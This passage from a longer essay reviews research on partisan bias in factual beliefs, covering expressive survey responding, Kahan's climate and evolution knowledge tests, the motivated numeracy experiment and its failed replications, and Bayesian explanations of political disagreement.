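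Studies of political rumors have generally found less pretense than the early studies of economic facts. In *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, Berinsky (2017) ran several experiments designed to discourage expressive answers to questions including whether Obama is a Muslim, and found that such answers were not very common. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* summarizes research in which participants chose a news source to consult before they answered. Payment narrowed the partisan gap only slightly, and people who stood to earn money were just as likely to choose a partisan source. If they had privately considered their side's outlets unreliable, the money should have led them to choose other sources.

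A list experiment can test whether people give partisan answers to impress whoever might see them. Researchers show participants several statements and ask only how many they agree with. Half of the participants see one extra statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts shows what share of people accept it without revealing what any individual thinks. If people were trying to impress others, this method should reduce partisan bias, but Graham found no sign that it did. The method is imprecise, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that any cheering in surveys is mostly for the respondent's own satisfaction. That fits Akerlof and Kranton's account of feeling like a member of a group better than the idea that people are signaling to allies. Surveys may therefore reveal little about how often people pretend in front of friends, who can reward or punish them for what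 they say.

### Beliefs made up on the spot

People can answer a survey question sincerely without holding a settled belief. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, found that people who said they were 100% certain of a falsehood about climate change or vaccine side effects often gave a different answer when asked again later. Such unstable answers aren't lies, but they also aren't the firm convictions people usually imagine when they read that millions of Americans believe something false. The claim that fraud decided the 2020 election seems to be partly an exception. Experiments found little evidence that people were only pretending to believe it. About half of those who endorsed the claim were confident in it and gave stable answers over time, while the other half only suspected it was true.

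Bullock and Lenz (2019) concluded in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* that partisan differences in survey answers often do not come from sincere, considered differences of belief, but that it is hard to determine what they do come from. This allows for a middle ground in which people answer sincerely without having considered the matter.

This weakens the version of the argument in which people protect cherished political convictions from the evidence. If the homeowner makes up her opinion about global warming each time someone asks, she is applying a rule of thumb, such as "my side is usually right". The rule could still serve her goals, since it gives her an acceptable answer with almost no effort. She would be closer to the voter Downs described than to the angry, confident voter Caplan set out to explain.

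The payment experiments also test Caplan's demand curve on political questions. As he would predict, people indulged their biases less when errors cost them more. He would also expect larger payments to have a larger effect, but the evidence for that is poor. In the second experiment by Bullock and colleagues, paying 10 cents reduced the gap by an estimated 56% and paying $1 reduced it by 80%, a difference that was only marginally significant. Stein and colleagues increased the payment fifteenfold and got a smaller reduction, though with participants from a different platform. Caplan could reply, as he did about earlier experiments, that nobody can learn much economics in a few minutes. That would explain why larger payments did not make people more accurate, but people who had only been indulging their biases should still have become less willing to bet on their side's claims.

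### Is the unpaid answer the real one?

Kahan thinks that experiments that pay people for correct answers measure the wrong thing. An ordinary citizen gets no money for being right about global warming, so paying her creates a motive she never has in political life. In a passage that Caplan quotes approvingly in *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, Kahan calls this motive "alien to subjects' experience in the real-world domains of interest". On this view, her unpaid answer shows how she thinks as a citizen, and paying her makes the answer artificial.

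In the first experiment by Bullock and colleagues, unpaid answers predicted votes better than answers given for a chance at a prize, which gives some support to the idea that people believe their unpaid answers. Among people who received no payment, answers that leaned one standard deviation further Democratic went with a 22-point increase in the chance of voting for Obama. Among those who could win a prize, the increase was only 13 points. But unpaid answers would also predict votes better if they were pure cheering, because cheering for a party and voting for its candidate both express loyalty to it. Similarly, asking people which party they like would predict their votes very well without measuring what they believe about unemployment.

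Some political scientists go further than Kahan and argue that it hardly matters whether a partisan believes what she says, since she will act on the loyalty behind it either way. Graham objects that behaving like a believer is not enough to make someone one. He thinks that whether the paid or unpaid survey answer matters depends on the situation a researcher wants to understand. If people are biased when they judge the economy in a survey, they are probably also biased when they judge it before voting, so a payment for accuracy that removed the bias would hide something real. If they are lying in the survey, the payment reveals what they think.

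People also change their answers when they are simply asked to be accurate. In the study by Prior and colleagues, this request worked as well as payment. In the fourth experiment by Rathje and colleagues, some participants read a short text saying that most people value accuracy and think less of those who share falsehoods, and were told they would get feedback on their performance. They accepted 44% of the true headlines that suited the other party, compared with 35% in the group that received neither the text nor payment and 49% in the group that could earn money. Kahan could say that people are rarely asked to be accurate in politics, which may be true, but the experience is familiar from other settings. Jurors and employees have it regularly, as does anyone with a friend who cares about the answer.

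The objection is also weaker for beliefs that guide private choices. A parent deciding whether to vaccinate her daughter already has a strong incentive to be right, so paying her for a correct answer about the vaccine's safety would imitate her real situation better than an ordinary survey question does. In the case of the inauguration photographs, the Republicans who said the smaller crowd was larger could probably see that it wasn't. Taking their unpaid answers as their real beliefs would mean that they misperceived the photographs.

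Kahan needs the objection less than he might have thought in 2015, when the largest estimates of how much partisans pretend were new. Most of the partisan gap usually remains when people are paid for correct answers, so paid answers also show that partisans often hold different beliefs.

### One person, two answers

Kahan suggests that the homeowner may have two opinions, rather than one real opinion that she either reports or hides. In his view, the wording of a question determines whether people answer it from what they know of the science or as members of their group. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, he tried to measure the two separately.

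Kahan began with a question from a standard test of scientific knowledge, which asks whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals. He gave it to a national sample of 2,000 adults, along with a broader test of science comprehension that covered basic facts, numerical skill and the habit of checking one's intuitions. At average comprehension, relatively nonreligious people had about an 80% chance of answering the evolution question correctly, compared with about 30% for relatively religious people. On other questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, religion made no difference at equal levels of comprehension. Religious people did no better on the evolution question as their comprehension rose, and those in the top 1% for comprehension had about a 23% chance of answering it correctly.

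Kahan then tested a version of the item that began "According to the theory of evolution". The difference between religious and nonreligious people disappeared, and in both groups those with higher comprehension were more likely to answer correctly. Religious people evidently knew what the theory claims. Classroom research has similarly found that students who reject evolution can learn how natural selection works, and that those who learn it best are no more likely to say afterward that they believe in evolution. Students who say they believe in evolution often cannot explain it.

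### The test of climate knowledge

Kahan's test of climate knowledge had to overcome two problems. People might use their answers to show which side they were on, so he began most of the items with "Climate scientists believe that" or something similar. They might also accept or reject anything alarming according to how worried they were, so he included both true and false alarming statements. A worried person who knew nothing about the science would probably agree, correctly, that warming will flood many coastal regions and, incorrectly, that it will increase skin cancer. A skeptic who knew nothing would tend to reject both statements. Only someone who knew the science would do well on both kinds of item.

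When Kahan asked the same people directly whether humans are causing global warming, about 75% of those on the left of the sample said yes, compared with 22% of those on the right. But scores on the climate test had no meaningful relation to politics, or to whether a person believed in human-caused warming. A conservative Republican with an average score had a better than 70% chance of saying that climate scientists expect coastal flooding. Most participants also knew that carbon dioxide raises temperatures, and conservative Republicans were as likely to know it as liberal Democrats.

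Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans also shared many errors. A liberal Democrat with an average score had an 80% chance of wrongly saying that climate scientists expect more skin cancer, and a conservative Republican with an average score had a 70% chance. Only about one in ten people with an average score knew that melting ice at the North Pole would not raise sea levels, because the ice is already floating. Most people on both sides seem to have relied on a correct but general impression that scientists consider warming dangerous, and agreed with almost any danger the test mentioned.

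The evidence is stronger on evolution than on climate change. On evolution, Kahan compared the same statement with and without an introductory clause, so the clause probably changed the answers. The climate test differed from the question about belief in other ways too. That question asked whether humans are causing warming, while many of the test items assumed they are and asked about the effects. A skeptic could agree that scientists expect floods from human-caused warming without conceding that humans are causing warming.

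Polls also provide some evidence against Kahan's interpretation. When they ask directly whether scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, about as many people say no as reject human-caused warming themselves. If conservatives know what climate scientists think, they ought to get this question right. Kahan suggests that skeptics hear the question as an accusation that they and everyone like them are idiots, and answer accordingly. He may be right, but this makes his theory hard to refute, because it can treat any answer that divides people by politics as an expression of identity and any other answer as knowledge.

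There is one independent check on whether the climate test measures knowledge. If it does, people who understand science better in general should score higher, whatever their politics. They did, although the correlation was modest (0.30), and it was equally strong on the left and the right. But liberals who understood science better were more likely to say that humans are causing warming, while conservatives who understood it better were less likely to say so.

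### Does knowing what scientists think mean believing it?

Adding "according to the theory of evolution" to a question about whether humans developed from other animals may remove the social pressure, but it also changes the question. A creationist can correctly say what the theory claims and sincerely think it is wrong, just as an atheist can explain what the Catholic Church teaches about the Trinity without believing it. A correct answer therefore shows that a person knows what scientists think, but not that she secretly agrees with them.

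Kahan recognized this possibility for climate change. He thought it unlikely, because people on both sides say that they respect scientists and that the scientific consensus supports their own position. He also thought the test would be useful either way, since citizens need to know what scientists think. But if the test shows that skeptics already know this, their respect for scientists should lead them to accept human-caused warming. Some may distrust climate scientists, though they respect other scientists. Some may accept the science but deny it to pollsters, which would be expressive responding again. Others may accept the science in some settings and reject it in others, which is Kahan's view.

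Asking what scientists believe cannot separate these groups, because all of them would answer correctly. Paying for correct answers would help only a little, since a skeptic who knows which answer the researchers will count as correct can give it without believing it. How people act when they have something at stake in the answer is better evidence. One suggestive case is the residents of southeast Florida who disagree about global warming but support preparing for rising seas. Suppose the homeowner tells a pollster the climate is not changing, then consults climate scientists' sea-level projections before deciding how high to rebuild her house. She is relying on their science, so it would be odd to say she knows it only as a fact about what others think. If she ignores the projections and rebuilds at the old height, she probably meant what she told the pollster.

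## Are better reasoners more biased by their politics?

Kahan proposed that people who reason more carefully are more polarized on contested facts because they use that skill to defend their group's position, a hypothesis known as motivated System 2 reasoning. A popular alternative explanation for why partisans might sincerely believe different things is careless thinking, in which people go with a gut feeling about which side is right and never check it. If carelessness is the cause, people who reason carefully and are good with numbers should be the least biased, whereas Kahan predicted that they would be the most biased.

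Much of Kahan's case that political bias serves people's goals came to depend on the prediction that better reasoners are more biased. Skilled reasoners should make fewer mistakes than other people and be better at getting what benefits them. So if skill increases bias, the bias looks less like a mistake.

### Why skill might help or hurt

Suppose the homeowner's friends oppose carbon taxes, and she reads a study that found a carbon tax reduced emissions without reducing employment. If careless thinking explains bias, she will dismiss the study on instinct, while a statistician with the same friends will check the figures and accept the study if it is sound. A statistician whose friends favor carbon taxes will be just as willing to reject a bad study. Skilled reasoners on opposite sides should therefore agree more than unskilled ones do.

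Kahan thought people could fit in without much skill, since they only need to pick up what their friends think. But he expected skilled people to be even better at it. The statistician can find weaknesses in the study that the homeowner would miss, and can work out which position on an unfamiliar technical question suits his side. He is also more likely to realize that a finding makes his side look bad, and so to feel threatened by it.

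The early evidence came from surveys. In 2012, Kahan and several colleagues measured the scientific knowledge and numerical skill of 1,540 American adults and asked how much risk they saw in climate change. Kahan (2015), in *What is the "science of science communication"?*, pointed out that if public ignorance explained the lack of concern, concern should rise with understanding. On average, though, the people who understood science best were no more concerned than those who understood it least, and members of opposing cultural groups disagreed most when they understood science well. Kahan reported the same pattern for nuclear power, fracking and private gun ownership, but stressed that it was unusual. People of all political outlooks largely agree on most risks, such as those from medical X-rays and artificial sweeteners.

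These surveys cannot show that skill makes people biased. People who understand science may also follow politics more closely and have read more of their own side's arguments, so their views could end up further apart even if they judge everything they read fairly. To test Kahan's hypothesis, researchers have to give people of varying skill the same evidence and compare how they interpret it.

### Judging a test of open-mindedness

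Kahan did this in the 2013 study that included the bat-and-ball puzzle. The puzzle is one of three in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people check answers that come to mind too easily. After the 1,750 participants took the test, Kahan told them all that psychologists believe it is good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. He also told one group that people who accept climate change tend to score higher, and another group that climate skeptics do. He then asked all the participants how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 6, that the test was good evidence of these traits. The table gives their average ratings.

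| What participants read about climate change | Left-leaning participants | Right-leaning participants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| People who accept it score higher | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Skeptics score higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Both sides rated the test more highly when its results favored them. The left's ratings moved by 0.86 points between the two versions and the right's by 0.75, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some psychologists had expected more of this bias from conservatives, whom they considered more closed-minded than liberals. Conservatives also scored about as well as liberals on the test itself.

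Kahan then compared people who solved two of the puzzles, which put them in about the top fifth of the sample, with people who solved none. Among those who read that climate skeptics score higher on the test, the gap between left and right in the chance of calling it valid was 28 percentage points larger for the high scorers, plus or minus 19. Among those who read that people who accept climate change score higher, the gap was 8 points larger, plus or minus 11, so it may not have been larger at all.

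Kahan had not predicted this difference. He later suggested that even careless readers understood the charge that skeptics are closed-minded, because it is familiar. They may have missed the opposite charge because it is less familiar and the wording was dense. This is plausible, and it fits his idea that skilled people notice more threats to their group. But it also means the experiment gives little support to his other idea, that skilled people are better at fending off those threats. When nearly everyone understood the threat, skilled and unskilled people were about equally biased.

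Kahan also warned that researchers disagreed about what the test measures. He thought higher scores on a test of people's willingness to revise their beliefs might predict less bias.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

A better-known experiment concerned numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers and the habit of doing so. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question numeracy test and the results of an invented study. In one version, medical researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes.

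| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't.

Patients who used the cream did worse than those who didn't. Of the 298 who used it, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't (84%). The researchers chose the numbers so that two shortcuts would wrongly make the cream look effective. One is to compare the 223 treated patients who got better with the 75 who got worse, which ignores what happens to rashes without treatment. The other is to compare the 223 with the 107 untreated patients who got better, which ignores that many more patients used the cream.

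For some participants, they swapped the column headings so that the same numbers showed that the cream worked. Others saw the same numbers in a study of cities, some of which had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns counted cities where crime had fallen and cities where it had risen. They swapped these headings for some participants too, so each participant saw evidence either that the ban reduced crime or that it increased crime.

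Across all versions, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream version, numeracy made a large difference to accuracy and politics made none. Only 48% of the more numerate half of the sample answered correctly, compared with 75% of the top tenth. In the gun-ban version, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly, and politics made a good deal of difference. Liberal Democrats did better when the data showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the data showed the reverse.

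More numerate people were also more affected by whether the data favored their side. Among participants who had answered three numeracy questions correctly, those whose side the data favored were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than those whose side it did not. Among participants who had answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points. The famous result is the difference between these gaps, 20 points plus or minus 16.

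It arose because numeracy helped people mainly when the right answer suited their politics. When it did, highly numerate conservatives were 21 points more accurate than less numerate ones, and the difference among liberals was 32 points. When it didn't, the advantage was 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, neither clearly different from zero. Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people started with a shortcut, like everyone else, but checked it only when they disliked the answer. A conservative whose shortcut suggested that the ban had increased crime would accept that wrong answer. If the shortcut suggested that the ban had reduced crime, he would do the division and find that the data supported his side.

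On this explanation, numerate participants seem to have gone wrong by failing to use their skill, rather than by using it to twist the evidence. They still gave more right answers overall than other people did. The philosophical paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* examines what produces the effect. One reason to doubt that group loyalty does is that people may recheck an answer simply because it surprises them.

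The estimate was also imprecise. A difference of 20 points plus or minus 16 could really be anywhere from 4 to 36.

### The first attempts to repeat it

In a small early replication attempt, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), Ballarini and Sloman found that people interpreted data in favor of their own side, but not that more numerate people did so more. They reported that they had failed to replicate the numeracy effect. Kahan objected in an email, published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that their sample differed from his in size and in how much participants varied in numeracy and ideology, and that calling the study a failed replication was misleading. A guest writer on his blog also asked, in *Key Insight* (2017), whether the study was a convincing replication.

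They had a point, because Ballarini and Sloman had only 55 participants. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of people, so a margin of 16 points with 1,111 people would be about 72 points with 55. A study that small could hardly have detected the effect or ruled it out. In 2017, Kahan and Ellen Peters also repeated the original experiment with 1,596 people and found the effect again.

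*Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) listed four successful replications: one by Kahan and Peters, two by other researchers using American political controversies, and one about climate change in Australia. But *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counted only one independent success, the Australian study, along with six failures and three mixed results.

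New studies account for much of the change, but the name "motivated numeracy" has also caused confusion. Connor and colleagues asked 746 people, most of them British, whether a stricter immigration policy had reduced radicalization. Participants read the table more accurately when it suited their outlook, and numeracy did not affect this bias. Connor and colleagues nonetheless wrote that they had reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, by which they meant the bias itself. Someone who reads only that the effect replicated could easily conclude that numerate people were more biased. (They had planned to recruit 1,600 people and ran out of money, so they may have missed a modest amplification. All participants had also spent ten minutes researching a related topic online, which might have changed how they reasoned.)

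Other teams got similar results. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, used five political topics and varied the difficulty of the numbers. They found that people were biased in favor of their own beliefs, but numerate people were no more biased than others. In Therese Lind and colleagues' Swedish study of refugees and crime, 69% of participants answered correctly when the answer suited their outlook and 51% when it did not, and there was no sign that numeracy widened the gap. Emil Persson and colleagues ran a preregistered replication with 3,000 participants, publishing their plan in advance so that they could not adjust it to fit the results. They found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias.

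The bias does not always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,500 Americans tables of made-up data about Covid-19 a week before the 2020 presidential election. Many of the tables concerned lockdowns, masks, a vaccine or hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted. Democrats and Republicans read the tables about equally well whichever side the data favored, and numeracy did not change that. Prior beliefs seemed to matter more. In a nonpolitical scenario, 86% of participants concluded that a dry cough was more common with Covid-19 than with flu, although half of the tables showed the opposite.

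### A test that met Kahan's objection

Kahan and Peters had argued that failed replications used small groups of convenient volunteers, who may not resemble typical Americans. To answer this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original experiment, from a panel of randomly chosen households across the United States. A member of the original research team agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each person saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same numbers as in the original experiment.

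People were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy did not change this gap. More numerate people were more accurate, but the estimated benefit of numeracy was almost the same when the answer suited their politics (0.111) as when it did not (0.110). The gap shrank only slightly, to 8.1 points, when the researchers accounted for people's prior beliefs about the policy.

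The results for gun control, the original topic, were in the opposite direction from Kahan's. The bias was 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance, as could a pattern for taxes that resembled Kahan's. None of the five topics showed a statistically significant effect of numeracy on bias.

The original experiment probably greatly overestimated the amplification, or there was none. Changes in Americans between 2013 and 2022 seem unlikely to explain the new result, because the two sides still disagreed about guns. It also seems unlikely that Stagnaro and colleagues altered how people approached the task by asking for their position on the policy just beforehand, since reminding people of their views should, if anything, have encouraged them to defend those views.

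### More recent experiments

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, repeated the skin-cream and gun-ban problems with 1,000 Americans from Mechanical Turk. Numeracy did not amplify bias toward a person's party, but more numerate people were more biased toward what they had expected the data to show. This was true even of the skin-cream problem, where 57% of those who saw it had expected the cream to make rashes worse. Group loyalty cannot explain that result, because people don't risk friendships by disagreeing about a skin cream. Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs confirming. More numerate participants also did worse than others when the right answer was that rashes or crime had decreased, which is unexpected on a test of numerical skill.

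*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 2,000 people in Britain, using invented data on whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for extremism. Participants again favored answers that suited their outlook, and numerate people did so no more than others. The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests because the researchers measured outlook with a scale of right-wing authoritarianism and kept only people with unusually high or low scores for the main analyses, which left about 320 in each experiment.

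In the second experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues showed people the same problem again with percentages added to the table. On the first attempt, 64% of people high in authoritarianism answered correctly when the data showed that prayer rooms increased extremism, but only 31% did when the data showed that they reduced it. With percentages, 64% and 62% answered correctly. The bias also shrank among people low in authoritarianism, but by less. Everyone saw the percentages on their second attempt, so practice may have helped. But in the first experiment, where participants also had a second attempt, an explanation of how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly. People seem to have accepted an unwelcome answer once they could see it without doing any arithmetic. This is consistent with their having relied on their beliefs to avoid a tedious calculation. It also fits Kunda's view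 that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can find a respectable case for it.

The table summarizes the main tests.

| Test | Participants | Political subject | More accurate when the answer suited their side? | Wider gap among numerate people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans | Gun ban | Yes | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 Americans | Gun ban | Yes | Yes |
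| Connor and colleagues | 746 people, mostly British | Immigration | Yes | No |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 Americans | Covid-19 | No | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Five topics | Yes | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 Americans | Gun ban | Yes | No, but wider between people with different expectations |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | 974 and 1,004 people in Britain | Prayer rooms | Yes | No |

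A weaker version of the original finding has held up better. A political subject may stop some numerate people from using their skill, even if it does not make them more partisan than everyone else. In the first British experiment, highly numerate people answered the skin-cream problem correctly 89% of the time but the political problem only 68% of the time. In the second, the figures were 85% and 75%. Less numerate people did about equally badly on both problems. Yu and Opfer also found that numeracy helped more with the skin-cream problem than with the gun-ban problem. Stagnaro and colleagues could not test the weaker version because all of their topics were political.

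### What the expressive account loses

Kahan and colleagues wrote that if biased political reasoning serves people by expressing their loyalties, the best reasoners should show the most bias. They took their results as evidence that citizens disagree on the facts because they are "too rational", not because they are too irrational. If bias does not increase with reasoning skill, this argument loses its main experimental support. A bias of the same size at every skill level might benefit the people who have it, but it might equally be a habit that skill does not correct.

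The expressive account could still be true even if better reasoners are not more biased. Kahan himself thought that people of modest ability could easily adopt their friends' beliefs. If so, a talent for statistics helps little with fitting in, and there is no reason to expect skilled people to be more biased. But the account then loses a surprising prediction that the careless-thinking explanation did not share, and it is harder to test if it is compatible with either result.

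The careless-thinking explanation also fits the evidence poorly. It predicted that numerate people would be less biased, but Stagnaro and colleagues found about the same bias at every level of numeracy. If people were only making arithmetical mistakes, those mistakes should not have favored their own side. So most of these experiments support some form of biased reasoning, though they do not establish that loyalty to a group causes it.

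The newer results do change what one should expect from teaching people to reason better. Kahan and colleagues valued such teaching but doubted that it would reduce political conflict over facts, since skilled people would use what they learned selectively. An example with invented numbers shows why the newer results are more encouraging. Suppose that 50% of less numerate people read a table correctly when it suits their side and 40% when it does not, while the figures for more numerate people are 70% and 60%. The bias is 10 points in both groups. But if the table shows that a gun ban reduced crime, most of the more numerate people on both sides will read it correctly, while only 40% of the less numerate conservatives will.

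These experiments don't explain why, in surveys, the people who understand science best disagree most about climate change. Reading one table for a few minutes is a small part of forming a political belief. People also choose what to read, remember some of it and argue about it with friends, and skill might increase bias at any of these stages. Or skilled people may know more of what their own side says. In that case, two statisticians could disagree about climate change more sharply than their neighbors do, even if each read a new table at least as fairly as the neighbors would.

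## Is group identity the cause, or do people start from different beliefs and sources?

Two people can read the same study, judge it fairly and still disagree about its subject if they disagreed enough beforehand. They may also get their news from different places and trust different experts. Some researchers think that partisans want the truth, and that these differences explain much of what Kahan attributes to group loyalty. On this account, the homeowner's friends influence her views on climate change because she thinks they are well informed, not because she is protecting her place among them.

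### Updating on the same evidence

Supporters of this account often use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that shows how far new evidence should change a belief. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Someone who thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true gives it odds of 4 to 1. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, writes the rule this way:

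prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are the person's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what they should be afterward.

Suppose the homeowner gives odds of 1 to 4 (20%) that humans are warming the planet, and a colleague gives odds of 4 to 1 (80%). Both read a study whose results are three times as likely if humans are responsible as if they are not. The colleague's odds rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. The homeowner's rise to 3 to 4, or 43%, so she still thinks the claim is probably false. Neither is biased, because both gave the study the weight it deserved. A second, independent study of the same strength would take them to 97% and 69%. People who weigh the same evidence fairly should eventually agree, but it can take a while.

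Fair reasoning can even make the parties look more polarized, as Kahan shows with an invented experiment. Three Democrats and three Republicans read a study with a likelihood ratio of 3. One Democrat raises the probability that humans are responsible from 33% to 60%, so all three Democrats, up from two, now think humans are probably responsible. One Republican moves from 1% to 3%. The other two had already read the study, so they rightly stay at 9% and 67%, and one in three Republicans still accepts the claim. Nobody misjudged the evidence, yet the gap between the parties has doubled from one third to two thirds.

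### What motivated reasoning would change

Bayes' rule describes how to update a belief using a likelihood ratio, but not how to arrive at that ratio. In Kahan's account, a politically motivated person unconsciously gives evidence more weight if accepting it would bring her beliefs closer to her group's. Suppose the homeowner and her colleague read two equally strong studies, one supporting human-caused warming and one against it. The studies should cancel out and leave them at 20% and 80%. But if each counts the study that supports their group's view in full and ignores the other, she falls to 8% and the colleague rises to 92%. Further pairs of studies read this way would drive them further apart.

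Kahan distinguishes protecting one's place in a group from confirmation bias, in which people judge evidence by whether it fits what they already believe. The two are easy to confuse because a loyal member's beliefs usually match her group's. In Kahan's view, her loyalty explains both her existing beliefs and her judgment of new evidence. A researcher can tell the two apart by changing what the evidence implies for her group without changing what she already believes. Her judgment of the evidence should then change if she is protecting her place in the group, but not if she is only comparing the evidence with her beliefs.

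### Kahan's design

Kahan's test gives everyone the same evidence and varies only its social meaning, or what accepting it would signal about a person's loyalties. In one experiment from 2011, Americans read about scientists with excellent credentials, such as a meteorology professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Half read that the professor considered global warming a high risk, and half that he considered it a low one. People tended to accept him as an expert on global warming if his position was the usual one among people who shared their outlook.

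In a 2012 experiment, people watched a film of a protest. Some believed the protesters were opponents of abortion outside a clinic, and others believed they were gay-rights advocates outside a military recruitment center. Among people who thought they were watching the same protest, those with opposing outlooks disagreed about whether the demonstrators had blocked pedestrians and screamed at them. People with the same outlook also disagreed about this when they thought they were watching different protests.

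This design avoids the problem in the invented experiment because it compares how people weigh the evidence, not what they believe afterward. Kahan also prefers it to a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read about studies of whether it deters crime. The researchers kept the studies' methods the same and switched the results. People rated the studies more highly when the results supported their views, and both sides said they had become more confident. But the researchers had just asked people for their opinions, so they may have denied being influenced to keep those opinions from looking uninformed.

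### The objection from prior beliefs

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), objected that many experiments on politically motivated reasoning vary two things at once. When researchers change whether a scientist agrees with a participant's group, they usually also change whether he agrees with what the participant already believes. A truth-seeking person should consider her existing beliefs when judging a source, much as a physicist should doubt a report of a perpetual motion machine.

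Kahan's result about scientists could come from people with no group loyalties, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a real expert is right about global warming 90% of the time, that a supposed expert is right half the time, and that a reader thinks a given professor is equally likely to be either. The reader is also 80% sure that warming is dangerous. If the professor says it is, she should raise her estimate that he is a real expert from 50% to 60%. If he says it isn't, she should lower it to 34%. A reader who is 80% sure that warming is harmless should do the reverse. The two readers would then disagree about the same professor's expertise, as Kahan's participants did.

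The first reader still takes the professor's opinion into account. If he says warming is harmless, her confidence that it is dangerous should fall from 80% to 63%, even as she comes to doubt his expertise. So a low rating of an expert does not show that someone gave the expert's opinion too little weight.

Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, sets out similar explanations for the other experiments before defending the opposite view. People who watched the protest may have expected demonstrators on their own side to behave better. Those who misread the gun-ban table may have shown belief bias, a tendency to find an argument more convincing when its conclusion seems true. This happens even with conclusions nobody has a stake in, such as "Mice are insects". According to a mathematical analysis by Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra, people who care only about accuracy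 can become more confident in opposite views after reading the same mixed evidence.

Some of Kahan's findings seem harder to explain this way. In one study, people who favored free markets rated evidence for global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to counteract warming. Geoengineering would reduce the need for limits on emissions, so accepting the evidence no longer threatened their support for markets. People who distrusted markets found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about stricter emission limits. Reading about a remedy should not affect how strong the evidence for the problem seems. But someone who suspected scientists of exaggerating the danger to justify regulation might sensibly trust them more if they seemed open to other remedies.

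*The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (Kahan, 2016) describes another study in which members of the public and law students were biased when they interpreted ambiguous statutes, while lawyers and judges were not. The lawyers and judges also had differing values, so political leanings do not make such bias inevitable. But legal training teaches people to set aside both their sympathies and their assumptions about the parties, so the study cannot show which of these biased the public and the students.

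### Trust in climate scientists

*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) makes a similar argument about trust. Two skeptics might each reject a scientific report on warming and accept an article calling it a hoax, one because he wants to remain a skeptic and the other because he wants the truth but distrusts climate scientists and trusts the newspaper that ran the article. They end up with the same belief, so their survey answers would not distinguish them. Political scientists call this the observational equivalence problem.

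Showing everyone the same message does not separate the two explanations. In an experiment by Toby Bolsen and James Druckman, a statement about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about the subject. It did not change the beliefs of knowledgeable Republicans, who may have been defending their position or may have had little trust in climate scientists.

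Even people who move further from a message's position may be seeking the truth. In another study, Republicans read one of eight messages in favor of government action on climate change, each from a Republican or Democratic former congressman. None of the messages increased their support, and three reduced it. Druckman and McGrath point out that a listener who thinks a speaker is knowledgeable but has opposing interests may reasonably do the opposite of what the speaker recommends. For example, a union member might grow more suspicious of a contract after hearing the company's lawyer praise it.

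People who are open to new information can still be misled by it. A video promoting a climate conspiracy theory, for example, made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about global warming.

Druckman and McGrath claim that there is little clear evidence for or against motivated reasoning on climate change, not that such reasoning is rare. Their argument also has a weakness, because trust can explain almost any result if researchers infer it from that result. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure how much people trust a source before showing them what it says.

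### Partisans as press secretaries

Williams agrees that most of the experiments fit both accounts, but he thinks motivated reasoning explains the wider evidence better. He compares partisans to press secretaries. People who identify with a party want it to win, so they look for ways to defend it, and in doing so they unconsciously change their own beliefs. They still have to respect plain facts, as a good press secretary does, because a defense that ignores them persuades nobody.

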